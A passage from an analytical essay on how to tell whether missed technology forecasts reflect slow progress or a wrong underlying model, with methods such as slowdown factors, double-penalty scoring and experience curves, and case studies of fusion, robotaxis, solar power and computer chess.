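A reviewer can grade a forecast only if it was published and is specific enough to check. Many professional forecasts belong to clients and never become public, as *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) points out, and clients have usually acted on them long before anyone could check. Mullins's team considered 761 forecasts specific enough to grade but could verify only 57% of them with the time and information they had. If events that happened leave more evidence than events that didn't, the unverified 43% probably contain a higher share of failures than the rest.

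Wording can also change the size of a date error. Muehlhauser quotes a forecast from 1964 that a central store of data "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast may have been right if "wide" means thousands of people, but it was decades too early if it means billions. The person choosing the meaning already knows how the internet developed. Kott and Perconti's experts also had to guess what vague forecasts meant, and may have guessed differently from one another.

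One protection is to seal a list of predictions and agree in advance how to judge them. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) looked for such tests in the forecasting of new research topics and found hardly any. The only work it found with an outside standard for success was by Klavans and Boyack, who made three-year forecasts for about 100,000 groups of scientific papers. Their forecasts exceeded the standard, a *critical success index* of 25%, in six of nine fields. The index divides the number of correct predictions by the total of correct predictions, false alarms and events that nobody predicted. The reviews of old technology forecasts leave out the events that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this omission perhaps the reviews' most serious limitation, since failing to foresee a weapon can harm an army as much as expecting one that never arrives.

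### Did the predicted cause produce the event?

None of these success rates depends on why the event happened. *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios* describes the usual practice of counting a forecast as right if someone implemented the technology. A forecast based on a wrong model therefore counts as a success if it comes true by luck. Likewise, a technology that arrives ten years late by a completely different route looks like a timing error. The event happened at the wrong time in 34% of failures up to 2018, so true timing errors make up at most that share.

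Some reviewers removed information that would help distinguish timing errors from model errors. Mullins's rules excluded forecasts of the form "because of X, Y will happen", on the grounds that nobody could verify them. Where forecasts said a technology would be available by 2020 if a certain line of research made enough progress, Kott and Perconti dropped the condition and graded only the claim that the technology would be available. This made the forecasts easier to compare, but a forecast that failed because the research was never funded would look the same as one that failed because its model was wrong.

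Armies often don't buy a new weapon until they need it, so Kott and Perconti accepted a tested system and did not require that an army had adopted the technology. A forecaster who was right about the engineering would not be marked wrong just because there had been no war.

The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), the most recent Japanese grading, covers topics from three surveys of the 1990s. The graders looked for published evidence that each topic had come about, and sent a questionnaire to experts when the evidence was inconclusive. One purpose was to analyse why some topics had not come about. The reasons matter because a topic counts as unrealised whether it lost its funding or proved physically impossible, but only physical impossibility is evidence against the core model.

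## Which observations can tell a slow process from a wrong model?

Besides a date, a core model usually implies which quantities should grow first, what should respond to them, and which steps should come before the event. These measurable steps, called *intermediate indicators*, can reveal a fault in the model years before the date passes.

### Five checks on a missed date

In the airliner forecast, battery storage is the input and the planes are the result. If storage had improved by 4% a year instead of 7%, it would have reached one and a half times its 2010 level in 2020 instead of 2016, and would reach twice its 2010 level in about 2028. If the core model is right, there should be no electric airliners at the end of 2020, but two-seat training planes should just be going on sale.

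| Check | Under a timing error | Under a model error |
|---|---|---|
| Did the inputs grow as assumed? | Storage grew by less than 7% a year, or a condition failed | Storage grew by 7% a year, conditions held, and there are still no airliners |
| Did the result respond as predicted? | Training planes went on sale once storage reached 1.5 times its 2010 level | Storage passed that level and nobody sold any |
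| Did the steps come in order? | Training planes, then applications for approval, then airliners | Planemakers skipped a "necessary" step, or got stuck on one the forecaster never listed |
| Were the conditions met? | Finished airliners are awaiting approval | Regulators are quick, but nobody applies |
| Does a rerun with the true inputs give the true date? | The model gives 2028, and airliners arrive at about that time | The model gives a date that is still wrong |

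The second check tests the core model most directly, because it compares the planes with the batteries and ignores dates. The fifth is a fair test only if the forecaster changes the inputs and nothing else. A forecaster who sees that planemakers haven't built anything, and then also raises the estimate of how much storage they need, is fitting the model to the result.

### The delay test

Suppose a forecaster expects five milestones in a project at months 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30, but they arrive at months 9, 18, 27, 36 and 45. Every milestone took 1.5 times as long as forecast, so one slowdown factor accounts for all five delays. Forecasters have estimated such a factor for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress.

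A rate error produces exactly this pattern when growth is exponential. At a growth rate of g a year, the time needed for an M-fold improvement is

time = ln M / ln(1 + g)

Changing g therefore multiplies the time to every milestone by the same factor. In the airliner example, a fall in g from 7% to 4% multiplies the time by 1.7 for both training planes and airliners.

Other causes of delay leave different patterns. Here are three possible histories of the project, with the ratio of actual to planned time in brackets:

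| Planned month | Steady slowdown | Late start | Growing obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 (1.5) | 12 (2.0) | 6 (1.0) |
| 12 | 18 (1.5) | 18 (1.5) | 15 (1.25) |
| 18 | 27 (1.5) | 24 (1.33) | 28 (1.56) |
| 24 | 36 (1.5) | 30 (1.25) | 47 (1.96) |
| 30 | 45 (1.5) | 36 (1.2) | 75 (2.5) |

In the late start, funding might have come six months after the forecaster assumed, which is an unmet condition, and the work then went at the planned pace. In the last column, the ratios increase with each step. The first milestone arrived on time, but the gaps between milestones grew from six to 28 months. Something the plan left out was probably making each step harder than the one before.

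Ratios can also widen because the project's inputs shrank. If the project lost staff every year, the gaps would grow even if the forecaster had judged the difficulty of each step correctly. It is therefore worth checking the inputs before concluding that the model is wrong.

### The 58-fold case again

In the 1,000-fold example, steady growth of 50% a year and an S-curve that starts faster but levels off at 100 both give a 58-fold improvement by year 10.

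Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, describes this kind of tie. He argues that evidence can usually bear on a hypothesis differently from its auxiliary assumptions, contrary to the view he attributes to Duhem and Quine. But he allows an exception. Sometimes two combinations, each pairing a different hypothesis with a different assumption, explain an observation equally well. Here the hypotheses are that growth continues or that it has a ceiling, and the auxiliary assumption is the early growth rate:

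| | Early growth of 50% a year | Early growth of 63% a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Growth continues** | 58-fold, up 50% in the last year | 135-fold, up 63% |
| **Ceiling at 100-fold** | 37-fold, up 32% | 58-fold, up 27% |

The level of 58 appears in both rows, so the forecaster can't use it to tell the hypotheses apart without knowing the early rate. The current growth rate distinguishes them whichever early rate is correct, because it is at least 50% if growth continues and at most 32% if there is a ceiling.

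The delay test gives the same answer more slowly. The forecaster expected performance to double every year:

| Improvement | Forecast year | Steady growth | Ceiling at 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | 1.7 (ratio 1.71) | 1.4 (1.43) |
| 8-fold | 3 | 5.1 (1.71) | 4.4 (1.46) |
| 32-fold | 5 | 8.5 (1.71) | 7.8 (1.57) |
| 64-fold | 6 | 10.3 (1.71) | 10.5 (1.76) |
| 90-fold | 6.5 | 11.1 (1.71) | 13.9 (2.13) |
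| 1,000-fold | 10 | 17.0 (1.71) | never |

The early milestones come sooner under the ceiling than under steady growth, so a forecaster who looks only at how late they are would favor the history that never reaches the forecast outcome.

Measurement error complicates the growth test too. If each reading can be 10% too high or too low, true growth of 50% could look like 23%, and true growth of 27% could look like 55%. One year's growth may therefore not be enough to distinguish them. By year 12, however, the levels will be 130 and 78, too far apart for errors of that size to hide the difference.

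### Rerunning old climate projections

Climate scientists have applied the second and fifth checks to real forecasts. A climate projection combines a model of how temperature responds to *forcing* with an assumption about how forcing will grow. Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. The modeller is responsible for the temperature model, but the growth of forcing depends on how much people emit.

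In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues examined 17 projections, the earliest from 1970. They compared the warming per unit of forcing in each projection with what actually occurred, without rerunning the old models. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations when judged by temperature alone, and 14 were when judged by the response to forcing.

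The best-known case is James Hansen's 1988 projection. The scenario he considered most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%, and critics have cited it as a failure of climate modelling. But forcing in that scenario grew 27% faster than it actually did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 shows that the model's warming per unit of forcing was about 21% too high, which is within the uncertainty of the observations. Part of that excess may come from comparing modelled air temperature everywhere with observations that use water temperature at sea.

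The same check showed that some forecasts were accurate partly by luck. Several models from the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere warms immediately, without the delay caused by the oceans absorbing heat, so their response was too strong. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too low, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change, a 1970 projection by J. M. Mitchell scores 0.91 for temperature and 0.41 for its response to forcing.

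The method works less well when the true inputs differ greatly from the assumed ones. Another of Hansen's scenarios, from the same model, failed the response check. Its forcing stopped growing after 2000, and warming that continues after forcing levels off makes the response look too strong. The true inputs can also be hard to determine. According to RealClimate, a climate science blog, scientists are still uncertain about the actual forcing.

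### Why a forecast failure need not refute a model

A model can also fail because the world changed after the forecaster finished it. The economists David Hendry and Michael Clements have studied this possibility in detail. Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, list nine sources of forecast error. They divide a model into fixed terms, such as an average or a steady trend, and terms for things that fluctuate. Three things can go wrong with each kind:

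- its true value shifts
- the model specifies it wrongly
- the forecaster estimates it badly

The other three of the six sources are inaccurate data, a change in the size of random shocks, and the accumulation of shocks over time. A rate error like the one in the 1,000-fold example is a badly estimated trend.

Hendry and Clements conclude that shifts in the fixed terms do the most damage. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, show why with an equation whose simplest version is

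y = θ + β(z − κ) + random error

Suppose batteries improve by an average of 7% a year, with faster improvement in years of higher research spending. A forecaster who doesn't know that spending matters will predict 7% every year. That will be right on average as long as average spending stays the same, because years of high and low spending cancel out. If average improvement drops to 4% for some other reason, a forecaster with a complete model who still assumes 7% will be wrong by an average of three percentage points a year. Forecast accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a model is complete. Hendry and Clements write that a failure "merely denotes that something has changed relative to the previous state".

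*Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure* (Castle, Hendry and Martinez, 2016) gives the example of Apollo 13. An oxygen tank exploded on the way to the Moon, and NASA's forecast of the arrival time failed completely. Nobody blamed Newton's laws, and NASA used the same laws and forecasting methods to bring the astronauts home. By contrast, clocks on satellites drift away from clocks on Earth, which does count against Newton's theory, because relativity predicts the drift and Newton's theory doesn't.

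The explosion was an unmet condition that engineers could confirm without looking at the arrival time, and the model then passed further tests. A technology forecaster who blames a change in the world should be able to offer similar evidence. In the battery example, θ might have dropped because a government cancelled a research programme or because manufacturers were approaching a chemical limit. The shift in θ would be the same in both cases, but a chemical limit is a cause that the core model omitted.

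Advice based on a model may be wrong even if the model is sound. Castle, Hendry and Martinez argue that repeated forecast failure nearly always discredits the story that accompanied the forecast, along with any policy justified by that story. For example, an airport that installed chargers for 2020 has wasted money even if the battery model was right.

Hendry and Clements's argument also weakens the delay test. In *Forecasting Pitfalls*, Hendry (2003) imagines a driver with a map on which one road in ten doesn't exist. If the false roads make journeys 10% longer on average, the driver can add 10% to every estimate and be right on average with a wrong map. No fixed correction will work if roads keep vanishing and new ones keep opening. So even when a forecaster can correct the dates with a constant slowdown factor, the model may still have some of the causes wrong.

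### Separating lateness from size

When forecasts are scored year by year, one that gets the timing slightly wrong can score worse than one that misses the event entirely. Suppose a forecaster predicts that airlines will receive 100 electric planes in 2020 and none in 2021, but all 100 arrive in 2021. The squared error is 100² for each year, or 20,000 in total. Someone who predicted no planes in either year would have a total squared error of 10,000.

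Weather forecasters call this the *double penalty*. A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place counts as a false alarm there and a miss where the storm was. According to *Quantifying double-penalty effects and mitigating their impact on forecast verification*, point-by-point scores also do not measure how far away the misplaced feature was. In the airliner example, the error would be 20,000 whether the planes came in 2021 or 2031.

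Timing errors are penalized most heavily when the event is sudden. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) calculates that a 50 km error in position is penalized 1,600 times as heavily for a thunderstorm system as for an atmospheric wave 40 times as long. Likewise, a technology forecast that is off by a year can still look good if it predicted a slow, steady trend, but looks entirely wrong if it predicted an abrupt breakthrough.

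The double penalty also rewards vagueness. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give the expected squared error as

σ² + 1 − 2σρ

where the real weather varies by 1, the forecast varies by σ, and ρ is the correlation between them. The error is smallest when σ equals ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, forecasting storms at full strength gives an error of 1, and forecasting them at half strength gives 0.75. GraphCast, an AI weather model trained on squared error, duly made a winter storm in February 2022 too weak. Subich and his co-authors retrained it with a score that separates the strength of weather features from how well they line up with reality. The smallest features that it could represent realistically shrank from 1,250 km to 160 km.

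Other methods measure the displacement directly. Keil and Craig (2009), in *A displacement and amplitude score employing an optical flow technique*, use an algorithm that distorts a forecast rainfall map to match the observed one. The distance the rain has to move is the displacement error, and the remaining difference in intensity is the amplitude error.

For floods, *Series distance* (Ehret and Zehe, 2011) likewise scores separately whether a flood occurred, how large it was and when it came. *A wavelet-based approach to assessing timing errors in hydrologic predictions* (Demargne, Seo and colleagues, 2011) explains that errors in a flood's timing and size often have different sources, such as the model of how rain turns into runoff and the model of how water travels downriver. Hydrologists can therefore use a wrong arrival time to work out which part of the model to examine. Even so, they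 routinely assess errors of size and rarely consider errors of timing, according to *Disentangling timing and amplitude errors in streamflow simulations* (Seibert, Ehret and Zehe, 2016).

*Dynamic time warping* is a common tool for data that form a single series over time. It stretches some parts of one series and compresses others to match a second series as closely as possible, without changing the order of events. The remaining mismatch is a difference in shape, and the amount of stretching measures the difference in timing.

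*Deep Time Series Forecasting with Shape and Temporal Criteria* (2021) reports that forecasting programs trained on shape alone learned to predict sharp jumps but had no control over when these came. The paper's alternative, DILATE, adds a separate penalty for timing errors. *Shape and Time Distortion Loss for Training Deep Time Series Forecasting Models* (2019) reports that DILATE beat ordinary squared error on both shape and timing in all six experiments. The improvement was statistically significant in five experiments for shape and three for timing.

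### A free stretch factor fits almost anything

Time warping would match all three histories of the five-milestone project perfectly, including the one with the growing obstacle, because the milestones always came in the planned order. A forecaster who may stretch each step separately can also match them all, for example by saying that the first step took 1.0 times as long as planned, the second 1.5 times, the third 2.2 times, and so on. These multipliers describe the past exactly but don't predict when a sixth milestone will come.

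Sober discusses this problem under the name of *overfitting*. Adding adjustable numbers to a model always allows it to fit old data at least as well, but often makes it worse at predicting new data. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how well a model will predict, by combining its fit with a penalty for each adjustable number. If arrival dates are typically about one month off for random reasons, his criterion becomes

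AIC = sum of squared errors in months + 2 × number of adjustable numbers

and a lower result is better. Suppose the steady slowdown was slightly irregular, with arrivals at months 9, 19, 26, 37 and 44. Three explanations of the delay then compare as follows:

| Explanation | Adjustable numbers | AIC, steady slowdown | AIC, growing obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slowdown factor | 1 | 6 | 399 |
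| A separate factor for each step | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Gaps that grow by a fixed percentage | 2 | 7 | 4 |

Multiplying the planned dates by a single factor is the best explanation of the steady slowdown, although five factors fit it perfectly. A single factor fits the growing obstacle poorly. The best value, about 2.07, would put a sixth milestone, planned for month 36, slightly before the fifth one actually arrived. Assuming that each gap is 47% longer than the last fits much better, but a forecaster who adopts that explanation has added a new cause to the plan and can no longer say that only the timing was off.

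With five data points, such calculations are only a rough guide. A simpler precaution is to estimate the factor from the early milestones, write it down and use it to predict the later ones. This also meets Lakatos's demand that a revised theory predict something new. In the steady slowdown case, the first two milestones give a factor of 1.5, which correctly predicts months 27, 36 and 45. In the growing obstacle case, they give 1.2, which predicts months 22, 29 and 36. The milestones arrive at months 28, 47 and 75, so the excuse fails at the first new test, and the error grows with each milestone.

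Passing this test can still be weak evidence for the core model. Castle and Hendry (2011), in *On Not Evaluating Economic Models by Forecast Outcomes*, compare judging models by their forecasts to "fools' gold", since a poor model can forecast well. In the steady slowdown, anyone who noticed that milestones were coming every nine months could have predicted the remaining three without knowing what they were. The success supports the new pace, but it is weak evidence about the core model.

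Milestones planned at unequal intervals make a better test. Suppose the forecaster planned them for months 3, 5, 12, 14 and 30, because the third and fifth looked especially hard. If the first two arrive at months 4.5 and 7.5, the factor is again 1.5, and the other three should come at months 18, 21 and 45. Someone who just repeats the last gap would expect them at months 10.5, 13.5 and 16.5. If they come at months 18, 21 and 45, the forecaster evidently understood which steps were difficult.

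The test also can't detect an obstacle that lies beyond the last milestone used. In the 1,000-fold example with a ceiling at 100, the first two doublings give a factor of 1.44 and an arrival date of about year 14. That factor puts the 32-fold level at year 7.2, and performance reaches it in year 7.8, which looks like an ordinary small miss. The forecast doesn't look seriously wrong until the 64-fold level, which arrives nearly two years late. Similarly, a forecaster who wants to test whether airlines will buy electric planes needs a milestone that depends on their demand, such as the first firm order.

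## What went wrong in forecasts of fusion, driverless cars, solar power and computer chess?

Four well-known technology forecasts missed their dates by between six years and several decades:

| Forecast | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A US demonstration fusion reactor (1976) | 1998, with enough funding | None by 2026 |
| A million Tesla robotaxis (2019) | 2020 | Tesla's service covered eight cities by December 2026 |
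| About 180 gigawatts of solar power worldwide (2010) | 2024 | Reached around the start of 2015 |
| A computer as world chess champion (1958) | 1968 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |

The fusion planners never got the funding their date depended on, so the missed date is little evidence about whether their physics was right. In the other three cases, the forecasters seem to have been wrong about part of how the technology would develop, as well as about the timing.

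### Fusion

A fusion reactor would produce electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) gives dates for a demonstration reactor, meaning one that electricity companies could copy. The planners did not control their own budget, so they worked out a date for each of five funding levels, which they called Logics:

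| Logic | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | Might never be built | – |
| II | Moderate growth | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Logic IV costs less in total than Logic II, mainly because the government would pay the programme's running costs for fewer years.

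The core model was a series of increasingly large machines, mostly tokamaks, which hold hot fuel in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. Under Logic III, a test reactor would start in 1981, an ignition or prototype reactor in 1985, an experimental power reactor in 1991 and the demonstration reactor in 1998.

In 1984, near the peak of its funding, Congress gave magnetic fusion roughly $470 million. That was about $300 million in 1978 dollars, less than the $413 million Logic II called for that year or the $648 million Logic III called for. Budgets then fell for more than a decade, which left the programme closest to Logic I.

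The funding condition was not met, and with so little money there would have been no reactor by 1998 even if the planners' model was right. The missed date is therefore not evidence for or against the model. An expert quoted by Gizmodo still expects progress "in proportion to resources and funding", but the plan was never properly tested.

The planners thought progress would depend on technical results as well as money. Under Logic III, they put the first tokamak demonstration reactor in 1995 if early results were good and in 2005 if they were disappointing. If results were poor in both physics and engineering, they would reassess the approach and set no date. Harvard's Belfer Center emphasises this technical difficulty, noting that even the easiest fusion reaction has proved extremely hard to exploit after nearly seventy years of research.

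ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, provides some evidence that lack of funding doesn't explain all of fusion's delays. When its members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected it to start operating in 2016. The schedule published in 2024 gives 2034 for the start of research and 2039 for experiments with the fuel a power plant would use. The members had committed to paying for the machine, but some of its largest components had defects that needed lengthy repairs. This suggests that the 1976 planners would have been late even with a Logic III budget. But ITER is only one project, and its members divide the work awkwardly, so it can't show that tokamaks are a dead end.

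### Has fusion always been 30 years away?

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 publications from the mid-1980s to 2022 that said how far off fusion was. Adding the years remaining to the year of the estimate gives the date that scientists were expecting. For a first demonstration plant, the curve they fitted implies:

| Time of estimate | Years away | Implied date | Slip rate since previous estimate |
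|---|---|---|---|
| About 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 | – |
| About 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 | 1.9 |
| About 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 | 0.95 |
| About 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 | 0 |

On these figures, the expected date slipped by almost two years per year in the 1990s, then gradually stopped slipping. Straight lines fitted to the same publications give average slips of about 0.75 years per year for a demonstration plant and 0.57 for a commercial one. Neither rate is statistically distinguishable from one year per year, which would keep the plant a constant number of years away, though the curves fit significantly better than the lines.

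The data are weak, however. Takeda and colleagues counted old jokes as estimates, so an author who wrote in 2003 that fusion had been 50 years away "since I was a boy" counts as predicting 50 years. They also recorded an estimate of eight years from a statement that most companies expected no fusion power until the 2030s "at the earliest". The recent improvement may partly reflect a change in who makes the forecasts, since many now come from private companies that need to attract investors.

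Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, recalls a worse record from his 60 years in the field. After ten years of research the reactor was said to be ten years away, after 20 years it was 20 years away, and after 30 it was 30. The predicted date moved back two years for every year that passed, a slip rate of two. That would have been reasonable only if the first forecasters had allowed for a substantial chance of a very long wait.

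As of 2026, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. The most important recent success came in December 2022, when the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had put in. But the lasers drew roughly a hundred times as much electricity as the pellet released. Many private companies are aiming for the 2030s, so most of their target dates can't be judged yet.

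### Driverless cars

In 2016 Ford said it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in commercial use by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Musk's core model was that Tesla's customers already owned cars with the necessary hardware, and that a software update would eventually let those cars work as taxis almost anywhere.

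The roboticist Rodney Brooks published his predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to grade them every year until 2050. He expected driverless cars to be adopted slowly because sensors were expensive, safety and liability rules did not exist yet, and the cars would have to cope with temporary signs, police officers and passengers. He thought services would begin in small areas of a few cities.

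His yearly scorecards also track 20 predictions that car and technology executives had made by 2017. As Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reports, 18 of them had fallen due and none had come true. His own did much better:

| Prediction for the United States | Brooks's date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in ten major cities, in cars that people also drive at other times | Not before 2025 | Waymo was in 14 cities by September, but with dedicated taxis |
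| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027–2031 | Brooks knows of no city considering it, except perhaps Singapore |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | Not before 2028 | Not yet |
| A driverless taxi service with free choice of stops in one major city | Not before 2032 | Waymo had something close to this in San Francisco by January 2025 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the executives. They predicted that a technology would arrive by a certain year, so they were wrong if it came late, while Brooks mostly predicted that it would arrive "no earlier than" a certain year, so he is wrong only if it comes early. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. The share was below 8.5% in 2025, so he was right, but he now says he was far too optimistic.

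Brooks's verdicts also depend on what "driverless" means. He wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service looked like the one he had predicted for 2032 or later, but he did not accept that it had arrived eight years early, because remote staff sometimes help the cars. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he later agreed to count services with remote help towards the 50-city prediction. His original post gives 2022 as the earliest year for a restricted taxi service in one city, while the scorecards give 2021.

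The prediction about banning human drivers suggests that Brooks's model was partly wrong too. It could still come true by 2031, but Brooks considers that deadline "in grave danger". He expected cities to set aside lanes and districts for driverless cars. Instead, Waymo taught its cars to share ordinary streets with everyone else. Brooks was right that deployment would be slow and local, but the need for separate lanes and districts has hardly contributed to the slowness so far.

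### What did the car companies leave out?

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary business in some places. Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. It operated in 14 cities that month, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Access was gradual in some of these cities, and Waymo announced only in October, in *From the road* (2026), that anyone could hail a car in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa.

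Rare situations probably explain much of the delay. A car that handles nearly all of its driving correctly still needs a way to handle the rest, and a large fleet encounters unusual problems every day. When the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars could treat these as four-way stops, but some sent confirmation requests to remote staff, who could not keep up. Stationary taxis then blocked several junctions. In May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways after several safety incidents, and it did not begin returning to them until the end of July.

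Waymo's solution was to add people, who were not part of the original idea of a self-driving car. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that the cars were believed to need remote help every few miles. Hubbard reports California figures that suggest they need it much less often, with 4.9 remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles. These figures count only stops, so they may miss help given to moving cars.

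Cost is harder to assess. General Motors closed its driverless-taxi company, Cruise, in 2024, a year after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian and Cruise suspended operations. Waymo still pays for remote staff, cleaners and gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. In the third quarter of 2026, its cars had no passenger on board for 47.9% of their miles in California. A forecaster could have been right about when the cars would drive safely and still have been years too early about when a company would make money from them.

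Regulation has caused delays, but it can't explain most of the gap between Tesla and Waymo. On an earnings call in July 2026, a Tesla executive attributed the company's slow expansion partly to rules that differ from city to city. But Waymo and Tesla both opened in Austin in 2025 under the same rules, and Waymo carried passengers there with nobody in the front seats while Tesla still used safety monitors.

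### Tesla's dates

Tesla's forecasts changed in what they predicted as well as when it would happen. In 2015 Musk expected full autonomy in about two years, and in 2019 he expected a million robotaxis in 2020. In 2025 he said Tesla's robotaxi service would reach half the US population by the end of that year. BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the service had reached only a handful of cities in Texas and Florida. Tesla's paying customers had travelled 380,000 miles without a safety monitor, while Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March.

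Musk's forecasts of when China would approve Tesla's driving software are simpler to compare, because the event stayed the same. In January 2026 he expected approval in February. According to 刘's report from the company's shareholder meeting, *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (2026), he hoped in December for approval that month. The expected date had slipped by about one month for every month that passed. The software still needs a driver's supervision, so approval would not mean that Tesla could run driverless taxis there.

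Brooks concluded in January 2026 that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service", and that its taxi without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment. That now looks too pessimistic. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported in August that the Austin fleet seemed to be fully autonomous. By December the service covered eight cities, and the taxi without a steering wheel was operating in Austin and Dallas. Tesla said its fleet had driven 10 million driverless miles, according to *特斯拉股东大会* (新浪汽车, 2026).

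Tesla's cars did eventually carry passengers without a driver, though later than Musk predicted. He also said they would soon do so almost anywhere, and that forecast has been less accurate. If Tesla had a general solution, the second city should have taken much less work than the first, and the service should have spread quickly once it started. Instead, Tesla has expanded city by city, much as Waymo did, and customers' own cars are still not working as taxis. Calling this a timing error would ignore most of what Musk predicted.

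### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes scenarios for the world's energy supply in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*. In the central scenario of the 2010 edition, the world would reach about 180 gigawatts of solar power in 2024. Matthieu Metayer, Christian Breyer and Hans-Josef Fell noted in a 2015 review that the world had passed this level in January 2015, nine years early.

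Forecasts in later editions were also too low. Many projected that annual solar installations would stay roughly level after publication, but actual installations kept growing, from around 17 gigawatts worldwide in 2010 to around 600 in 2024.

Someone who expected solar panels to keep getting cheaper had good reason to doubt these scenarios. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of building an aircraft fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. This relationship is called an *experience curve*:

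cost = C₀ × (Q / Q₀)^(−b)

Here C₀ is the cost when total production is Q₀, Q is total production at a later date, and b measures how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of total production cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), called the *learning rate*. For solar modules the learning rate has been roughly 20% over the long run, so b is about 0.32.

At the end of 2010 the world had about 40 gigawatts of solar power, and by the end of 2020 it had more than 700. That is slightly over four doublings, so the formula predicts that the cost would fall to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 40% of its 2010 level. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of solar costs for the same decade from large models of energy and the economy. Their figures make it possible to compare the methods:

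| Method | Yearly fall in cost | Total fall, 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 2,905 projections | 2.6% | 23% |
| Fastest of those projections | under 6% | under 46% |
| Experience curve with actual production | 9% | 60% |
| Farmer and Lafond's long-run trend for solar modules | 10% | 65% |
| What happened | 15% | 80% |

The comparison is rough because the experience curve and the long-run trend describe modules, while the other rows cover whole solar power systems. Even so, both simple methods came much closer to the actual outcome than the average projection did, though they still underestimated progress.

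The experience curve has an advantage in this table because it uses production figures that nobody knew in 2010. With the IEA's 180 gigawatts instead, it would have predicted a fall of only 38% by 2024. The curve gives the cost at a given level of production, but a forecaster also needs to know how much people will buy at that cost. Cheaper panels increase sales, which reduces costs further. A forecaster who ignores either effect can have the right learning rate and still be years late.

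### Can a scenario be wrong?

The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. Its central scenario shows where the policies governments have adopted or announced would lead, so that governments can decide whether to change them. When China and other countries later gave solar power much more support, the scenario's main assumption no longer held.

This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the 2010 figure as a simple prediction. If the IEA had said "180 gigawatts in 2024 unless governments do more", and governments did more, the result would not contradict it. The agency also can't be expected to guess which laws a parliament will pass in ten years.

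But a conditional forecast can still be wrong. A fair test would rerun the 2010 model with the policies that governments actually adopted. If the model still projected that installations would level off, it would be wrong about how buyers respond to falling costs. This probably explains part of the error, because the agency kept erring in the same direction after solar power had become cheap enough to compete with little or no subsidy in many places.

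The distinction between a scenario and a forecast also matters less to people making decisions. A company planning a gas power station needs to know how much solar power it will compete with, and the central scenario looks like an answer. If the IEA thought policies would probably become stronger, it could have published a separate forecast that allowed for this.

### Computer chess

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. They based this on progress in programming computers with *heuristics*, the rules of thumb that people use to find good solutions without checking every possibility. A human player considers only a few promising moves, and they were working on a chess program that did the same.

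In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. The title was not at stake, so Deep Blue never became champion, but few people would reject the forecast for that reason. The victory came 39 years after the forecast, instead of ten. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, which is not how people play.

Researchers could see long before 1997 that the route had changed. Near the original deadline, the best programs could beat only amateurs. In the early 1970s David Slate and Larry Atkin, who wrote the then leading program, stopped trying to select promising moves and had the computer examine every move to a certain depth, and their program improved. About ten years later, Ken Thompson tested his chess machine, Belle, at different depths and found that each extra move it looked ahead, counting each player's move separately, added roughly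 200 points to its rating.

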